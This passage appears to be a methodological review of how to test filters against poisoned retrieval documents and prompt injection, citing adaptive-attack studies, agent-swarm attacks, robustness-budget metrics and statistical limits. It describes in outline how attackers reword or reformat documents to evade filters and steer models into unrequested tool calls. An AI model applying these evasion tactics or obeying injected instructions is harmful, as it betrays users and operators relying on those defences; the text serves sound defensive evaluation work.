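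The abstract says the attack changed "only the document formatting", which is debatable. Removing a question leaves the document's claims unchanged, and a question at the top of a page works much like a heading. But the attacker deleted words, which no normalisation step could restore. Unlike a new font or an extra line break, the deletion also had a drawback for the attacker, because those words were the half of PoisonedRAG's design that gets the document retrieved. The change is best seen as a borderline case of surface-form evasion.

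A more serious objection is that the reported fall from 79% to 1% for the original documents depends on knowing in advance what the attacker wants to influence. In the experiments, the filter's list of questions covered the attacker's targets. Without that list, every original document would have had a pattern score of 0, and the filter would almost certainly have let them all in.

Some operators could come close to that. A company help desk, for example, has records of what people ask, and a few hundred questions may cover most of its traffic. An attacker who targets a rare question would still get through. The check is easier after retrieval, when the system has the user's question and can look for it in the five documents it has found. Screening at the two points is equivalent only if the operator's list includes the question, though Mohanty and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.

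At either point, the rule would also block legitimate documents, such as an FAQ page that repeats users' questions word for word. The operator would have to exempt such pages, and an attacker could then format a poisoned document to look like one.

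## How to test a filter against an attacker who knows it

When Mohanty and colleagues let their attacker know one rule of the TriShieldRAG filter, the filter lost nearly all of its measured protection. Image-classifier researchers had repeatedly seen this happen between 2017 and 2020, and most of their testing rules also suit document filters.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that a person notices nothing but a classifier changes its verdict. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting them and bypassed all ten by giving the attack a different objective for each detector. The detectors relied on properties that their designers thought every adversarial example must have, and an attacker who knew the property could avoid it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses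 in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists Carlini and Wagner's advice to later researchers, which includes using strong attacks, testing on several image datasets, and reporting false alarms as well as detections.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. Standard attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to change the classification. Some of the defences made the gradient useless to the attacker but left the classifier just as easy to fool by other means.

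*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects accepted testing practices and suggests new ones. Researchers should state exactly what the attacker knows and can do, report accuracy on unaltered inputs, and plot the attack's success against its budget. They shouldn't test only with attacks they used in training. They should also check that the adaptive attack does better than generic ones, since one that does worse is probably badly designed. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) works through the paper's checklist.

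Even with a checklist, designers kept overestimating their defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) covers thirteen defences whose designers had already evaluated them for robustness. For each one, the researchers read the paper, wrote down why the defence might still fail and built an attack around the best explanation. According to Mohanty and colleagues, the outcome was the same as before. The researchers concluded that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test behind it, not that the techniques were worthless.

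### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that language-model researchers forgot these lessons. Designers tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

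A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that help a model keep to the user's request, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected commands, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

Four of the twelve defenses were filters. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter could catch them only by also blocking more harmless text.

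The attacks behind these figures reworded instructions instead of changing their layout or encoding. After each attempt, the search program also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, neither of which would normally be available to someone who posts a web page and waits for a crawler. For both reasons, the figures are not evasion rates for poisoned documents.

Automated search also missed weaknesses that people found, so a filter that passes an automated test may still fail against a human attacker. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time.

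### Ten rewrites and 320 attempts

In November 2026, Wei and colleagues published a test that gave the attacker a fixed number of tries. Their defence, ShieldRAG, scores how strongly each retrieved document's words overlap with the question's. It drops documents that score below −1.5, which tend to be off topic, and those above 2.0, which may have copied the question. The model answers from each remaining document separately, and the system uses those answers to search for further evidence. The model bases its final answer on that evidence and its own knowledge.

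The attacker in this test knew both thresholds. GPT-4o received a poisoned document and its current score, then rewrote the text to bring the score into the permitted range while still supporting the false answer. Wei and colleagues planted five documents for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and varied the number of rewrites per question.

| Rewrites per question | Poisoned documents that passed the filter (of five) | Questions with poisoned evidence in the second search | Attack success rate |
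|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 56% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 61% | 22% |
| 5 | 1.89 | 64% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.27 | 65% | 27% |

The filter did much worse than the whole system. Ten rewrites more than doubled the number of poisoned documents that passed, but the attack success rate rose by only seven points. Wei and colleagues' claim of diminishing returns after five rewrites holds for the second search, but the number of documents passing the filter was still climbing at ten. The five documents shared those ten rewrites, an average of only two each. The attacker also received no feedback from the final answers, a limitation Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

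*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), also from November, reports attacks with a much larger budget, made directly on models with no filter in front. Sixteen AI agents worked together on each of 100 simulated tasks, sharing notes and their best results, and tried to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Each agent could test 20 attempts, or 320 in all. The table shows the share of tasks in which no attempt succeeded when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, ran the agents.

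| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | At the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model, but "resists 87% of attacks" and "resists 66% of attacks" are both correct descriptions of it. With a weaker attacker, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, it resisted 100% at 150 attempts. A robustness figure therefore needs a budget beside it:

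R(b) = the share of targets on which none of the first b attempts succeeds.

The number b is not enough, because some attempts are more useful to the attacker than others. The report should also name the model that generated the attacks and the feedback it received. Whether the attacker carries lessons from one target to the next matters even more. In Kurakin and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance at 150 attempts was 5% when the attacking agents added each successful strategy to a shared list that began empty, and 35% when the list stayed empty. An attacker who finds a layout that evades a document filter can reuse it in the same way.

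An operator also cannot calculate R(b) from the single-attempt success rate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The actual rate rises more slowly, probably because some targets are much harder than others, so testers have to measure R(b) directly.

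### Publishing the features and switching them off

A test of surface-form evasion should start with a full description of the filter: every feature it computes, its thresholds, the cleaning steps that run before it, and the feedback that someone submitting a document receives. Testers need this information to design an attack specifically for that filter, and others need it to judge whether they did.

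Publishing a filter's details could also help attackers. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that relies partly on a hidden prompt. They succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON works and 95% of the time when they simulated an attacker who did, so secrecy prevented about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. An operator can keep that benefit by giving the details only to its testers, but it should report the results for an attacker who has them.

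The next step is to switch off one indicator at a time and rerun the filter on the same poisoned documents. If the detection rate drops sharply, the filter depended on that indicator, and an attacker can evade the filter by avoiding whatever triggers that indicator. In TriShieldRAG, all of the detection came from a search for copied questions.

Switching off one indicator at a time can also miss a weakness, because two indicators may catch the same documents. Suppose every test document contains both a copied question and a stock assurance, and either is enough to block it. Switching off either indicator alone changes nothing, so the filter looks robust, but an attacker who removes both cues gets every document through. Testers should therefore switch off pairs too. Six indicators make 15 pairs, which take little time to test if the filter only does simple arithmetic.

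Testers should repeat the exercise on the documents by removing the cue. Editing a real document also changes other features, so the result can differ.

### Varying the four causes

A filter that handles disguised letters may still fail on long documents, so the test set should cover each of the four causes of evasion separately, using the same wording for the false claim throughout.

| Cause | What testers change | What they compare |
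|---|---|---|
| Formatting cues | Titles, headings, paragraph order, copied questions | Scores with and without each cue |
| Character encoding | A few important words, then the whole text | Scores before and after normalisation |
| File structure | The file format and the parser | The text the filter receives and the text in the index |
| Length | The amount of harmless text and the position of the claim | Scores with the claim at the start, in the middle, at the end and across a window boundary |

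Testing one change at a time shows the developer what to repair. Tests of combined changes should follow, because real attackers can use several at once, and two that seem harmless alone may get past the filter together.

### Checking that the attack still works

To check that an altered document still conveys the same message, readers can list the claims in both versions without knowing which is the original. A language model could do this faster, but Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool automated judges, which are also models. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

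Retrieval needs to be tested on the real system because settings that seem minor affect it. Mohanty and colleagues indexed only the body of each passage, without its title. When they embedded titles and bodies together, the new vectors for longer passages had a cosine similarity of only 0.43 to 0.68 with the stored ones. Changing a title might therefore have no effect on retrieval in one system and a large effect in another.

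The speed of the search matters too. Large indexes use approximate search, which misses some documents that an exact search would find. If n of the k retrieved documents are poisoned and the search finds a share r of the clean ones it should, Mohanty and colleagues estimate the effective poison fraction as

n / [n + r(k − n)].

If an exact search retrieves five documents and one is poisoned, the poisoned fraction is 0.20. The fraction rises when a faster, approximate index misses some of the clean documents. At the usual setting, the index found 0.98 of the clean documents (r), and the poisoned fraction was 0.203. At the fastest setting, r was 0.72, which gives a fraction of about 0.26. A test on a slow, exact index would therefore underestimate an attack on a system tuned for speed.

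To check the effect on answers, testers should also run the altered documents against the same system with the filter switched off. If the attack fails there too, its failure with the filter on doesn't show that the filter works. Narisetty and colleagues had this problem in one of their three groups of tasks, where a small model ignored every injection even without a defence. The 0% success rate with the defence was therefore not evidence that it worked.

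Narisetty and colleagues' overall result needs similar caution. They tested Progent, a defence that limits which actions an AI agent may take. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack against it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack disguised the malicious action as a routine step, which probably also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They acknowledge that the 2.6% figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

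A test can also make a defence look worse than it is. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, examined a benchmark that added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, attack success without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The equivalent mistake in a RAG test would be to put poisoned documents directly into the prompt and report the result as if the retriever had found them.

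### The evasion check

Before reporting any attack success rate, testers should confirm that the altered documents pass the filter. Mohanty and colleagues' software scored every adaptive document with the same code that the defence used and stopped the run unless every score fell below the threshold. They released this evasion check with their other code.

Without a count of how many of the attacker's documents pass the filter, the attack success rate doesn't show whether the filter worked. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, the filter may have blocked most of the documents, or it may have let them all in and the model may have ignored them. An operator would keep the filter in the first case and might drop it in the second.

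Stopping the run is appropriate when an experiment measures how well later defences work after the filter has failed. In a test of the filter, testers must include blocked documents in the total. If 60 of 100 altered documents pass and 45 of those change an answer, the end-to-end success rate is 45%. Excluding the 40 blocked documents would raise the rate to 75%, which overstates the attack's success across the full set.

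Testers should submit the file as an attacker would and run it through the production parser and normalisation, because a document that gets past the filter as a string in a test script may not get past it as a PDF. They should also confirm that the filter blocks the unaltered versions.

### Searching within a budget

After these checks, the tester can look for better evasions. It makes sense to start with the easiest attack and try harder ones only when it fails. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a defence this way. It uses a language model to rewrite whatever a tool returns, leaving out suspicious instructions. Existing attacks never succeeded against it on a group of tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. Seven prepared templates that disguised the instruction as ordinary data succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks, and ten rounds of adaptive search raised the total to 30%. An operator learns more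 from the breakdown than from the total, because the 12.5% is what an attacker could achieve without any search.

For a document filter, the lowest budget is zero test submissions, where the attacker has only read the filter's description. Higher budgets might allow ten or a hundred submissions per question, with the attacker first seeing only the verdict and then the score. Someone should also spend a few hours trying to get past the filter by hand. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers do this themselves, since they know best where the weaknesses may be.

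Testers should develop the attack on one set of questions and measure it on another. If they try 20 layouts on the same 100 questions and report the best, some of its success may be luck. They should also decide in advance which result would count against the filter. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away a failure by calling the attack unrealistic.

### Holding out whole families of change

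Developers often respond to a successful evasion by adding examples of it to the filter's training data, and the filter then does well in tests on similar examples. The spam and PDF studies found that such retraining worked well against the same kind of attack and poorly against others. Nasr and colleagues found the same with language models. Their adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a defence trained on examples of attacks.

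Developers should leave one of the four families of changes, such as every change of file structure, out of training and then test the filter on it. Testing on a random fifth of the altered documents wouldn't show how the filter handles unfamiliar changes, because the other four fifths contain nearly identical ones. Developers should repeat the test with each family and report the worst of the four results. If the detection rates were 98%, 97%, 95% and 20%, the average would be 77.5%, but an attacker would choose the family with 20%.

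This advice also applies to hand-written rules. A developer who has seen all the test documents will write rules that fit them, so someone else should prepare the final test set.

### Harmless documents with unusual formatting

A filter that blocked every document would pass all the tests described so far. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a prompt-injection detector on τ-bench, a set of realistic tasks for AI agents. The detector reduced attack success from 56% to 0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 52% to 7%. Reporting only the attack success rate would have hidden this drop.

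The set of harmless test documents should include the kinds that a rule against odd formatting is most likely to flag wrongly, such as FAQ pages that quote users' questions, scanned PDFs with an invisible text layer, papers with unusual fonts, Russian or mathematical text, source code, and contracts that share a template. A random sample of ordinary pages is too easy a test.

Testers should measure the false alarm rate separately for each kind of document. Suppose they test 100 harmless documents of each of ten kinds, and the filter blocks 40 of the scanned PDFs and nothing else. The overall rate of 4% might seem acceptable, but the filter would block about 40% of an archive of scans. Testers must also use the same thresholds for harmless and malicious documents, or they could report a detection rate and a false alarm rate that the filter never achieves together.

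### Reporting every stage

The final report should give three figures for both the original and altered documents, with and without the filter: the share of documents that pass the filter, the share of those that the retriever returns, and the share of target questions on which the attack succeeds. In Wei and colleagues' table, ten rewrites more than doubled the number of poisoned documents passing ShieldRAG's filter but barely changed the attack's success rate. An operator who copied the filter without the second search would get much less protection than that success rate suggests.

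Mohanty and colleagues recorded which documents each of their three checks blocked or dropped and how each model voted. They say they learned from this record, rather than from the overall success rate, that their original result had depended on a single indicator.

### What 100 trials can show

Suppose an attacker fails in all 100 trials. The true success rate could still be well above zero, because an attack that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The usual upper limit is the rate p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

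(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

For n = 100, p is 2.95%. To lower the limit to 1%, testers need 299 trials without a success, and for 0.1% they need 2,995. The same calculation applies to false alarms. If a filter accepts all 100 scanned PDFs in a test, it might still block almost 3% of such files in use.

This assumes that the trials are independent, and five documents written for one question are not, because they share a subject and a false answer. The formula for correlated voters applies here too. With m documents for each of Q questions and a correlation r between the outcomes of documents for the same question, the effective number of independent trials is

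Qm / [1 + (m − 1)r].

For 100 questions with five documents each, the limits after no successes are:

| Correlation within a question | Effective number of trials | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Testers who don't know the correlation can use the number of questions as a cautious sample size. When they resample their results to estimate a margin of error, they should draw whole questions, keeping each question's five documents together.

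If all 500 altered documents pass, the same calculation gives a lower limit on the evasion rate of 99.4% if the documents are independent, or 97% if only the 100 questions count as independent. Both limits apply only to the change tested, on similar documents. Testing 500 documents with the same title removed provides no evidence about disguised letters or split files.

When two attack success rates on the same questions differ only slightly, a report should include the number of questions that changed in each direction, because the rates alone don't show how easily chance could explain the difference. In ShieldRAG's test, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 27% on the same 100 questions. If the rewrites made the attack succeed on seven more questions and fail on none where it had succeeded before, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 64 tests. If the attack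 instead succeeded on 17 new questions and failed on ten where it had succeeded before, chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in four tests.

Repeated runs address another source of error, the randomness of the models' answers. Mohanty and colleagues found that attack success rates differed by ten percentage points or more between pilot runs on the same ten questions with identical inputs. With 100 questions, the rates varied by at most 2.3 points.

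### Whether the worst case matters

Some operators will object that few real attackers resemble the ones in these studies. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power because they want to find out whether a defence can be broken, regardless of cost. They argue that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours. That standard is sensible for cryptography, but someone planting a false refund policy in a shop's help pages is unlikely to rent a cluster. A filter that stops everyone who won't spend a day on the attack may therefore be well worth running. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers.

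Attackers often find feedback harder to get than computing power. If a crawler visits a website once a week, an attacker who needs 150 successive attempts would wait almost three years, and the operator might notice the strange pages. The attacker avoids both problems if the operator uses an openly released filter with its default settings, because the attacker can run a copy and test as many documents as they like.

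The best reply to the objection is that some evasions need neither computing power nor feedback. Mohanty and colleagues tested the weakest adaptive attacker they could construct, and describe a filter that fails because of an omitted string as "beaten by someone who read the specification". This finding is more useful to most operators than one from a white-box attack, because almost anyone who might want to plant a document could evade a filter this way.

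A weak attacker's success doesn't show how badly the filter would do against a strong attacker, or whether a repaired version would resist the attack. Failure by a weak attacker shows even less, so a filter that withstands someone who has only read its description still needs the tests with larger budgets if the documents are valuable enough for an attacker to make the effort.

The same attack budget can also achieve more as models improve. In Kurakin and colleagues' study, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 attempts when three earlier Gemini models ran the attacking agents, but only 87% of attacks when it ran the agents itself. Anyone who can pay for the newest model can use its skill as an attacker without being skilled themselves. An operator who tested a filter against last year's models should therefore repeat the test with current ones, even if the filter hasn't changed.
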